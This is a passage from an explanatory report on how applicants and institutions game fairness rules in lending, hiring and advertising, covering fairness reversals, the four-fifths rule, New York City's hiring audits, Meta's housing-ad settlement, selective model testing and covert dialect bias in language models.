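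If scores are spread evenly and group A is larger, a bank that considers both kinds of mistake equally bad will choose a threshold of 80. That stops unqualified people from getting loans by gaming their scores, but it shuts out everyone in group B with a true score between 60 and 70. Thresholds of 80 for A and 70 for B would avoid every mistake, but the bank would have to use group membership in its decisions, which US lending law forbids.

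Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019) found the same pattern in a more general model where one group always finds it harder to change its behaviour. As *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) summarises it, the most accurate rule accepts unqualified people from the advantaged group and rejects qualified people from the disadvantaged one.

Hu and colleagues also showed that subsidising group B's costs can make things worse for both groups. Suppose group B in the example is the larger one, so the bank starts with a threshold of 70. A subsidy then cuts group B's cost to $50 a point. Both groups can now buy 20 points, so the bank raises the threshold to 80. A person in group B with a true score of 65 used to pay $500 for 5 points to get a loan, and now has to pay $750 for 15. Qualified people in group A pay more too, and only the bank gains. In this model the subsidy is a cobra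 effect, because the people it was supposed to help pay more than they did without it.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this harm by the social burden, which is the average cost that qualified people would have to pay to be accepted, whether or not they decide to pay it. If qualified people's true scores run evenly from 60 to 100, a threshold of 70 imposes a burden of $62.50 in group A and $125 in group B. A threshold of 80 raises these to $250 and $500. When the groups have the same scores but one pays κ times as much per point, the gap between their burdens is

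(κ − 1) × the burden on the cheaper group

so it grows whenever the threshold rises. Milli and colleagues prove that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, a decision-maker can't gain accuracy by guarding against gaming without increasing the burden on qualified people.

The gap can also grow when gaining a point is equally hard for everyone. In the 301,536 American credit scores that Liu and colleagues also used, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so each rise in the threshold left more of them needing to raise their scores. The scores are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed how much effort a point takes, so their calculation can't establish how large the burden is in practice.

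They also cite a case from university employment. Many American universities let new parents of either sex stop the "tenure clock" and so get an extra year before the decision on a permanent post. A study by Antecol, Bedard and Stearns found that the gap between men's and women's tenure rates widened after universities adopted these policies. The suggested reason is that women did more of the childcare, while men got more research done in the extra year. If universities meant the policy to help women win tenure, the result is a cobra effect.

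Milli and colleagues recommend a compromise between ignoring gaming and eliminating it. A university might drop an admissions test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars and adds little to its predictions. A company might raise its threshold gradually, because people take time to learn how to game a new system.

### How a fair model can become the less fair one

The problems described so far arose from unequal costs or unequal scores, without a fairness rule. *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when a model is trained to narrow the gap between groups and people then misreport their features. The paper defines a fairness reversal as a case where the gap ends up at least as large as under an ordinary model trained only for accuracy.

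Consider two groups of 100 applicants each, in which everybody can add up to 10 points to their score at the same cost.

| True score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 40 | 35 |
| 60 to 69 | 25 | 10 |
| 50 to 59 | 10 | 25 |
| Below 50 | 25 | 30 |

If everyone were honest, an ordinary model with a threshold of 60 would accept 65 people from A and 45 from B, a gap of 20. A fairness-trained model with a threshold of 70 would accept 40 and 35, which appears to cut the gap to 5. But if everyone inflates their score by 10 points, the fairness-trained model accepts everyone with a true score of at least 60, and the gap returns to 20. The ordinary model then accepts everyone with a true score of at least 50, which is 75 people from A and 70 from B, a gap of 5. Group B also gets 25 fewer loans under the fairness-trained model than under the ordinary one.

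The reversal happens because the fair model narrowed the gap by levelling down. It rejected people from group A who were just above the old threshold. They are now just below the new one, so a small lie is enough to get them accepted. Estornell and colleagues prove that if a fair model accepts only a subset of the people the ordinary model accepts, some amount of gaming causes a reversal. They found no reversals when a model narrowed the gap mainly by accepting more people from the disadvantaged group.

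Reversals also require a moderate amount of gaming, since the fair model is fairer by design when there is no gaming, and both models accept everyone when gaming is unlimited. Reversals are unlikely if training puts a large weight on fairness. With a modest weight, the easiest way to narrow the gap is often to reject borderline members of the advantaged group. Unfortunately, most developers want a modest weight because it preserves accuracy.

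Estornell and colleagues tested four kinds of ordinary model and three fairness methods on five standard datasets, and found that reversals were common but not universal. The table gives selection rates before any misreporting for three models that each used only two features.

| Favourable prediction | Advantaged group, ordinary → fair | Disadvantaged group, ordinary → fair | Reversal after gaming? |
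|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Men: 63% → 42% | Women: 45% → 39% | Yes |
| Low crime in a community | White: 84% → 62% | Non-white: 26% → 23% | Yes |
| Passing the bar exam | White: 64% → 62% | Non-white: 35% → 51% | No, over a broad range of gaming |

In the income case, the fairness method reduced the gap between men and women from 18 points to 3 almost entirely by lowering men's rate, and women's rate fell too. In the bar exam case, most of the change came from accepting more non-white students.

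How often reversals occur depends heavily on the choice of data and features. In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, an earlier version of the work, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) found that reversals were common on the bar exam data when the models used more features. They were infrequent on the COMPAS reoffending data with all the available features, partly because the most predictive features were less closely tied to race. Software simulated all the gaming in these experiments by searching for each person's best lie. People can't misreport a whole community's crime figures in quite that way, so the experiments show that reversals are possible with realistic data, but not how often they happen in practice.

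Letting the model use group membership does not remove the danger if people can also lie about their group. In the experiments with such models, the reversals were even more pronounced, and the gap changed abruptly once it became easy enough to claim membership of the other group.

A stricter model is harder to fool, which is some consolation for the decision-maker. Estornell and colleagues prove that the fair model can also become the more accurate of the two after applicants game them. A bank that checks its profits may therefore be satisfied with the fair model even though it has made lending less equal.

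The minimum rate constraint that Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed against levelling down should also make reversals less likely, because it pushes a model towards accepting more people. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* instead suggests choosing the rule that keeps the highest error rate of any group as low as possible after people have responded to it. But error rates don't measure how hard successful applicants found it to change their features, and *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) points out that this is often harder for people from minority groups.

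### Whether to publish the fairness rule

Hardt and colleagues doubt that a decision-maker can prevent gaming for long by keeping the rule secret, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models applicants who estimate an unpublished rule from whatever data they can gather.

*Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng et al., 2026) argues that full secrecy also harms honest applicants. Suppose a bank sets thresholds of 70 for group A and 50 for group B to equalise its selection rates, but everyone believes that the threshold is 60. A woman in group B with a score of 45 could gain 10 points and needs only 5, but she gives up because she thinks she needs 15. A man in group A raises his score to 60 and is unexpectedly refused. The paper concludes that secrecy reduces the number of qualified people accepted and increases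 the effort required of applicants in both groups. The claim about effort is a little too strong, because if every point takes the same effort, reaching 70 in two steps is no harder for the man than reaching it in one.

Under one proposal, the decision-maker publishes a list of fairness rules it might be using, such as equal selection rates or equal error rates, without saying which one is in force. Applicants at first treat each rule as equally likely. After each decision, they use Bayes' theorem to give more weight to the rules that would have made the result likely, and then choose how to change their features next time. In simulations on three real datasets and one synthetic one, this partial disclosure led to smaller gaps in selection rates than full disclosure did, and the decision-maker often accepted at least as many qualified people.

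The advantage may not last. Lv and colleagues prove that applicants' beliefs converge on the true rule, so they eventually know as much as they would under full disclosure. In one set of runs, the gap in selection rates rose from 0.170 after 5 rounds to 0.188 after 40 when applicants learned slowly, and from 0.182 to 0.196 when they learned fastest. The simulation lets each person apply up to 40 times. Few people apply for 40 loans, but a paid adviser could learn the rule on behalf of many clients who can afford the advice.

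A more basic objection to secrecy is that it denies people the reasons for decisions about them. Someone who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether a refusal was a mistake, or what to do differently next time. Hardt and colleagues note that regulators sometimes require transparency for such decisions. Philosophers including Munch, Bjerring and Mainz, whom Penn and Patty cite, have asked whether a right to an explanation depends on how much is at stake. They point out that many small decisions can add up to a large effect on a life. By that reasoning, even a partly secret rule for minor loans needs some justification.

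Hiding a rule discourages applicants from improving as well as from gaming it. Penn and Patty cite a 2020 model by Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod in which the decision-maker benefits from making the rule public when the same effort raises both the score and the true outcome. The case for secrecy is therefore weakest where applicants can become better borrowers or employees by following the rule.

### Steering behaviour with unequal consequences

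Penn and Patty's own model assumes that people respond by improving. Each person decides whether to comply with some requirement, such as filling in a tax return correctly. Complying makes a favourable decision more likely but not certain, because the institution sees only imperfect evidence. A person complies if the cost is no more than

r × (TPR − FPR)

where r is the value of a favourable decision, TPR is the chance of one for people who comply and FPR is the chance for people who don't. The institution can influence behaviour through r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes.

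Suppose that, in both groups, an institution gives a favourable decision to 80% of people who comply and 30% of those who don't, and that a favourable decision is worth $2,000. Complying raises a person's chance of a favourable decision by 50 percentage points, so people comply if it costs them $1,000 or less. Let the costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000, centred on zero in group X and on $1,000 in group Y. (A negative cost means the person would rather comply anyway.) About 84% of group X and 50% of group Y will comply. The error rates are the same in both groups, but 93% of favourable decisions in group X go to people who comply, compared with 73% in group Y.

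The institution can avoid this conflict, which follows from Chouldechova's identity, by making a favourable decision worth $4,000 to group Y. People in that group will then comply if it costs them no more than $2,000, so 84% of them will again comply, and both the error rates and the predictive values will be equal across the two groups.

However, the same decision is then worth twice as much to one group as to the other. Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable if costs are higher throughout one group's distribution, as they are here. Their own version of this example raises compliance in group Y from 16% to 50% by making a favourable decision worth nothing to group X, a simplification that few institutions could copy.

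Equal stakes are sometimes enough to make the two groups behave alike. If costs in group X are centred on zero but twice as spread out, a favourable decision worth $4,000 to everyone brings compliance to 84% in both groups. If group Y's costs are centred on −$1,000 instead, equal stakes make the groups behave alike only if the institution punishes compliance, which lowers it to 16% in both. The statistics would then be perfectly fair, but far fewer people would comply than if the institution had done nothing.

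Penn and Patty compare unequal stakes to fines that rise with income and to means-tested benefits. The comparison is imperfect because those policies depend on a person's own means, whereas a larger reward for group Y would also go to members who have no trouble complying. In the United States, stakes that depended on race or sex would raise the same legal problem of disparate treatment as separate thresholds. The method also needs a good estimate of how hard it is for people to comply, and it cannot change a past conviction or an existing illness. The construction in the proof equalises error rates by deciding some cases partly by lottery, and Penn and Patty present it as a proof of what is possible, not as a recommendation.

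### Choosing a school under the Texas top ten percent rule

Texas provides one of the few well-studied cases of applicants adapting to a real diversity policy. After a federal court barred race-conscious admissions there, the state began in 1998 to guarantee a place at any of its public universities to students who finished in the top tenth of their high school class. Because many high schools were mostly white, mostly Black or mostly Hispanic, legislators expected a rule based on class rank to admit more minority students without mentioning race.

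A student's class rank depends on their classmates' performance as well as their own. A student who would rank 15th of 100 at a competitive school might rank 5th at the neighbourhood school and get the guarantee by going there. The student who would have ranked 10th at the neighbourhood school then drops to 11th and loses the guarantee.

In *Jockeying for Position* (2013), the economists Julie Berry Cullen, Mark Long and Randall Reback compared students' school moves between eighth and tenth grade before and after the rule. They estimated that at least 5% of the students with both a motive and an opportunity to choose a school strategically did so. These students tended to pick the neighbourhood school over a more competitive magnet school (a selective or specialised public school). Whatever their own race, they typically displaced minority students from the top tenth, which slightly reduced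 the minority share of those who qualified.

The effect is modest, and most students lacked either the motive or the opportunity to change schools. It is also a loss only relative to the same rule without strategic moves. The rule would be a cobra effect if fewer minority students got into the universities than if Texas had not passed it, and a slight reduction in their share of the top tenth is far from enough to show that. Changing schools to gain a few places in class rank can also mean giving up better courses and old friends, which probably kept many families from trying it.

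## Institutions that pass a fairness test without widening access

Institutions adapt to rules, as applicants do. An employer or advertising platform that has to meet a fairness measure will probably look for an easy way to meet it. The easiest way may be honest and still leave the protected group with no more jobs, or no more chances to hear about a flat, than before.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted common guidelines on hiring tests and other ways of selecting staff. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, if the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure puts the group at a disadvantage. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is not the legal standard for discrimination.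 The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal law against job discrimination, calls it a rule of thumb. But a ratio below 0.8 can attract an investigation, so employers have good reason to stay above that level.

Suppose an employer hires 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women. The women's rate is 67% of the men's, and the employer can raise that figure in several ways.

| What the employer does | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio |
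|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Hires one man fewer | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Attracts five more men and rejects them | 6 of 15 | 4 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Puts off three women it would have rejected | 6 of 10 | 4 of 7 | 0.95 |
| Hires one woman more | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.83 |

Only the last change gives another woman a job, and it raises the ratio less than recruiting men in order to reject them.

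The guidelines address part of this. A gap smaller than a fifth can still count as adverse impact if the employer has discouraged applicants from one group. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. That exception is sensible, because an employer who tossed a coin for each of 10 men and 10 women would get a ratio below 0.8, for one sex or the other, about 56% of the time. The guidelines help less with the case in the third row of the table, because an employer can easily describe a drive for more applicants as ordinary recruitment.

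The rule may not last much longer. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring, apparently those of 1978.

### Two limits on managing the total

An employer that selects people in several stages can reject many members of a group at one stage and offset this by favoring those who remain at a later one. The 1978 guidelines largely tolerated this, since the agencies said they would not usually act against an employer whose overall figures met the rule. The Supreme Court was stricter in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982).

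Connecticut required state employees who wanted to become welfare supervisors to pass a written test. Of the Black candidates, 26 of 48 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), so the Black pass rate was 0.68 times the white rate. Some of the Black employees who had failed the test sued the state. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 of the Black candidates and 35 of the white ones, which made the Black promotion rate over the whole process 1.7 times the white rate. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was no defence. The law protects each person's opportunity to compete, so promoting some Black candidates did not make up for excluding the 22 who had failed a test that might have had nothing to do with the job.

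*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits when an employer can discard test results to avoid a racial disparity. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams in 2003. Among candidates for lieutenant, 58% of white and 32% of Black firefighters passed, a ratio of 0.54. The city feared a lawsuit from the minority candidates and threw the results out, which removed the disparity on paper but left everyone without a promotion. Eighteen firefighters, 17 white and one Hispanic, sued. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was itself discrimination. An employer may do so only with strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case, and a ratio below 0.8 is not enough on its own.

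Employers remain free to design a fairer test before anyone takes it. Neither ruling stops them from changing who applies.

### Interviews for jobs already filled

Some employers set targets for who is interviewed instead of who is hired. An interview takes only an hour or two, so such a target is easy to meet. In 2020 the American bank Wells Fargo adopted a policy that at least half of the people interviewed for most US jobs paying over $100,000 should come from under-represented groups, such as women and racial minorities. In May 2022 the *New York Times* reported that, according to current and former employees, managers had interviewed such candidates for jobs they had already promised to somebody else.

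Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, which ended without charges. Shareholders sued Wells Fargo, arguing that it had misled them about its hiring, and in 2025 the bank agreed to pay $85 million to settle while denying wrongdoing. The settlement covered investors who had bought the bank's shares, not the job candidates who were allegedly interviewed for positions they could not get. No court decided whether the interviews were a sham.

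If the allegations are true, the policy improved a number and wasted candidates' time. It would count as a cobra effect only if fewer of those candidates got jobs than would have without the policy, and nobody has shown that.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the results of bias audits but sets no minimum score. The law, which the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor reports an impact ratio for each group, calculated much as it is under the four-fifths rule. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3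 can still comply.

The employer also decides whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion or can overrule a human conclusion. Two employers can therefore buy identical software and have different duties. An employer can avoid the law by telling its recruiters to give the score no more weight than the interview, and no outsider can check whether the recruiters follow that instruction.

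This makes compliance very hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have used no such tool, judged that theirs was exempt, put the report where it was hard to find, or ignored the law. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but had refrained from using them for jobs in New York.

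Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8, but the published ratios are probably not representative. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Wright and colleagues explain why a lawyer might advise against publishing. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published low ratio can serve as evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more.

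Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers evidently do publish unflattering results. This finding conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier study, in which 2.3% of all ratios were low, because a single audit can contain many ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial groups and every combination of them has up to 23. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, roughly four in ten audits of that size will contain at least one.

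A good ratio, on the other hand, may mean little, for reasons that are within the rules:

- For tools that give scores, auditors compare the shares of each group that score above the median. Suppose 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women do, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200 and 140 of them are men, the ratio among those who get an interview is 0.43.
- An auditor may use invented test data when real data are too scarce. Some audits used scores from a random number generator. About half of every group will then score above the median, whatever the tool does to real applicants.
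- Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's published audit may contain few or none of its own applicants.
- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

The missing data could change many of the results. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and that the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 of 150 and the ratio 0.6. If all 50 were women whom the tool selected, the ratio would be 1.27. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were divided among the groups like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

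Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, adds that the city had flagged only one problem and had received two complaints in two years. Applicants can't tell whether a tool covered by the law has scored them, so few are likely to complain.

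The department has promised to adopt most of the state's recommendations, and it has a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff for complex investigations. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their hiring tools. Nobody yet knows whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or had no effect. That makes the law a disappointing remedy, but there is no evidence that it has caused a cobra effect.

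### How Meta agreed to balance its housing advertisements

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, accepted much more demanding terms in 2022, when it settled a US Department of Justice case accusing it of discriminating in who saw housing ads. Even when an advertiser asks Meta to show an ad to everyone in a city, the audience can be mostly white or mostly female, because Meta's software favours the users it predicts will click. The settlement required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System to counteract this for housing ads, with court oversight planned until June 2026.

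The system compares two sets of shares. The eligible ratio of a group is its share of all the ads that Meta showed, in the past 30 days, to users who fit the advertiser's criteria. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad, where an impression is one showing of the ad to one user. The variance (not the usual statistical quantity of that name) is

½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

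where the sum runs over the groups. Meta calculates it separately for gender, which it takes from users' profiles, and for race, which it estimates from surname and postcode. Suppose the eligible ratios are 15% Black, 20% Hispanic, 55% white and 10% other, and the ad's delivery ratios are 5%, 15%, 72% and 8%. The differences are 10, 5, 17 and 2 points, so the variance is 17%. This means that 17 of every 100 impressions would have to go to a different group for the shares to match.

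The settlement sets coverage targets, which are the minimum shares of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. The remaining ads can be further from balance.

| Variance no higher than | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by gender | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| 5% by gender | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| 10% by estimated race | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| 5% by estimated race | 56.8% | 61.0% |

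Meta meets the targets by changing bids. Whenever a user opens one of its apps, the ads that could appear compete in an automatic auction, and the one with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Meta normally sets the bid itself, within the advertiser's budget. The new system multiplies the bid by another factor to make the ad more or less likely to win.

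For a hypothetical flat, let the bid be 10 and the quality score 0.05, and let women click 2% of the time and men 1%. The ad's total value is 0.25 for women and 0.15 for men. If a rival ad is worth 0.20, women see the flat and men see the rival. Multiplying the bid by 1.6 for men raises the value to 0.21, and men see the flat too. Multiplying it by 0.7 for some of the women lowers the value to 0.19, and those women no longer see it. Both changes reduce the variance, but only the first tells anybody new about the flat. (The real system does not receive a user's race or sex. It learns from past data whether raising or lowering a bid for a user with a certain profile tends to reduce the variance.)

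### What the settlement left open

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways Meta could satisfy these terms without improving access to housing.

The terms count impressions instead of people. If the target is an even split, Meta can show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman and achieve a variance of zero. The target is also based on impressions, so if 100 eligible men and 100 eligible women use Facebook but the men see twice as many ads, the eligible ratio for women is a third.

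The coverage targets also count every ad equally, regardless of how many impressions it has. Because 81% of the larger ads must meet the 10% limit for race, Meta may let 19% miss it and may choose which ones. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues sampled nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes impression figures. The largest 19% of these ads held 78.9% of all impressions, while a random 19% held about 19%. Meta may let 39% of ads miss the 5% limit, and the largest 39% in the sample held 90.3% of impressions. Impressions may be less concentrated among housing ads than among political ones. The calculation shows what the terms permit, not that Meta exempted large advertisers.

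Finally, the settlement sets no minimum for an ad's total impressions, so Meta may level down, as in the second change to the bid above.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checks, as an outside reviewer, whether Meta meets the targets. Meta proposes the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and pays it. Every four months Guidehouse receives Meta's figures for each ad, recalculates the variance and compares the results with the targets. It runs no test ads and gets no information on what advertisers pay, so it would miss all three problems even if its calculations were correct.

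Imana and colleagues propose a fix for each. Meta could count people instead of impressions, meet the targets separately for small and large campaigns, and keep the system from reducing an ad's total impressions.

### Paired tests of the system

To test what the system does in practice, Imana and colleagues ran each of six ads twice, with the same budget and equally balanced audiences of North Carolina voters. They declared one copy as a housing ad, which switches the system on. Meta may reject undeclared housing ads, so they had to use ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service instead. With two characteristics (race and gender) and three audiences for each, they had 36 pairs. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

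The system met the settlement's requirements. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. The gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

But the copies with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. These are almost the same finding, because reaching a tenth fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. Advertisers paid for the better balance without knowing it, because Meta doesn't report the adjustments to them.

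An underserved group can gain even when an ad's total audience shrinks. Imana and colleagues estimate that the system's target for Black users in these tests was 42% of impressions. An ad that would have reached 320 Black people out of 1,000 falls 10 percentage points short of that target, a variance of 10%. If the correction meets the target but the ad reaches about a tenth fewer people, it reaches about 379 Black people. When the original gap is small, the loss of audience is more likely to outweigh the better balance. With a target of 45% men, an ad that would have reached 420 men out of 1,000 people reaches about 406 after the same correction.

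The results for the hair product, which Meta's software tended to show to Black women, fit this calculation. In all three pairs that measured gender, the copy with the system on reached fewer women and fewer men. It reached fewer people in both racial groups in only one of the three pairs that measured race. If access is the goal, the system had a small cobra effect in the pairs where both groups lost reach. The researchers corrected their figures for men after publication and report that this did not change their conclusions.

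The tests have other weaknesses. Nobody outside Meta knows the true eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the results of the ads with the system on. This meant those ads were bound to look fairly close to the target. The two copies of an ad also went to different people, so that the copies wouldn't bid against each other, but they then faced different competitors. Most importantly, the tests used $20 ads for shampoo or golf, while a landlord's campaign can run for weeks. The system takes a few hours to start working, and both the balance and the cost might be different in a longer campaign.

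Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets, but it made much less difference there. When the researchers declared the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users made up 55% to 60% of its audience, compared with 43% to 44% when they declared it as a housing ad and 60% to 65% with no declaration.

The higher cost was avoidable. Imana and colleagues also divided the $20 into four separate $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the large majority of 36 comparisons with Meta's system, the separate campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, and most advertisers don't know the race of the people they want to reach. Meta could split the budget for them using its own estimates of race, but this would treat users differently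 by race more openly than the present system does, and a court might object.

### Choosing a model by its test result

Meta had to meet its targets on ads it was running. But makers of hiring or lending models usually test them in advance on a sample of past cases, and a model can pass that test and fail later without anyone intending it.

American law gives companies a reason to test many models. A company can lose a disparate-impact case even if its practice serves a real business need, when a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need equally well. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that such an alternative almost always exists for a model with a disparate impact, because many models can predict the same outcome with equal accuracy. So a careful company trains many models and keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups.

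Searching equally accurate models for the one with the smallest gap in approval rates is worthwhile, but it makes the chosen model look fairer than it is. Suppose a bank trains 20 such models. Their true gaps average 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3, and sampling error in the test also has a standard deviation of 3. The model with the smallest measured gap will, on average, have a measured gap of about 2 points and a true gap of about 6. The difference of about 4 points is due to chance, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. This is not a cobra effect, since a gap of 6 points is still better than the average of 10, but a regulator who required a gap below 5 would have passed a model whose true gap is above that limit.

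In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) demonstrate the problem on mortgage applications from Boston. They trained four types of model to equalise selection rates for women and men, using ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap in the division that flatters logistic regression most |
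|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression is by far the worst of the four on average, but a bank that used only the division in the last column would have judged it the fairest. On a set of German credit records, its gap was 9.2 points on average and 0.8 points in its best division. The researchers picked these divisions to show how badly a single test can mislead, so the table doesn't indicate how often this happens.

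More test data from the same place will reduce this kind of luck, but it will not help if the model is then used on a different population. Black, Gillis and Hall also trained and tested the four models in urban Suffolk County, in the Boston area, and then applied them to a more rural part of the region. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. The random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk, 1.0 points, just below the support vector machine's 1.1. In the more rural area, the random forest's gap was 5.9 points and the support vector machine's was 2.7, so the random forest was no longer the fairest model.

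A company that wants to deceive its auditors can exploit the same weaknesses by reporting only the favourable results. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this to researchers publishing only their statistically significant findings.

The defences against bad luck also make deception harder. A company can average the gap over many divisions of the data, check the chosen model on cases not used to choose it, and keep testing the model once it is in use. Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers register in advance which fairness tests they will run, and document every analysis. Courts have long expected people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is more than chance or a convenient choice of measure, and the researchers argue that a company claiming its model is fair should have to meet the same standard.

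## Language models trained or told not to show bias

An auditor can test a hiring or lending model by comparing its scores for different groups. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text, so many tests of their fairness look at what they write about groups, typically checking whether a model agrees with a racial stereotype. But some employers and lenders now use these models to screen applicants, and there the harm comes from unfair rejections. What a model writes about a group is then a proxy target for how it treats the group's members.

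Overt bias is prejudice in what a model states about a group. Covert bias is prejudice in the model's choices about people, often when only a name, dialect or address hints at their group. A developer who addresses only overt bias may get a clean test result without changing those choices.

### Bias hidden in word vectors

An early example comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. Researchers measured the gender bias of a word w by

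w · (he − she)

which is positive if the word's vector lies closer to "he" than to "she". One method of removing bias set this number to zero for words such as "nurse" that have no gender by definition. Another trained new vectors with most of the gender information in a single coordinate, which users could then drop.

Removing gender from word vectors may achieve little. Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, and the first is gender. Let "nurse" be (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" (−0.5, 0.7) and "captain" (0.6, −0.7). Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves "nurse" and "receptionist" close together and "captain" far away, so a program can still identify which words used to count as female.

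Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found the same in real vectors. They used software to sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters by similarity. After the first method, the clusters matched the original gender of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before. After the second, they matched 85.6%, compared with 100%. The methods hid most of the bias but did not make it worse. A program that screens résumés could therefore still learn to favour men from the words in their résumés. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the formula measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it, which makes this a causal case of Goodhart's law.

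### Judging people by their dialect

Modern language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and pick up prejudices from that text. Developers then usually train them with human feedback, which means that people rate the models' answers and the training makes the kinds they prefer more likely.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether training language models not to show bias removes covert racism as well as overt racism. They gave 12 models short texts in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or in standard American English. The models then had to predict what the writer was like, from prompts that did not mention race. GPT-4 favoured words such as "intelligent" and "brilliant" when asked directly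 about African Americans, but "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant" for writers of African American English.

The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. An earlier version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, describes imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When sentencing murderers, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of those who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English. No court decides cases like this, but the texts differed only in dialect or in the topics people tend to write about in it.

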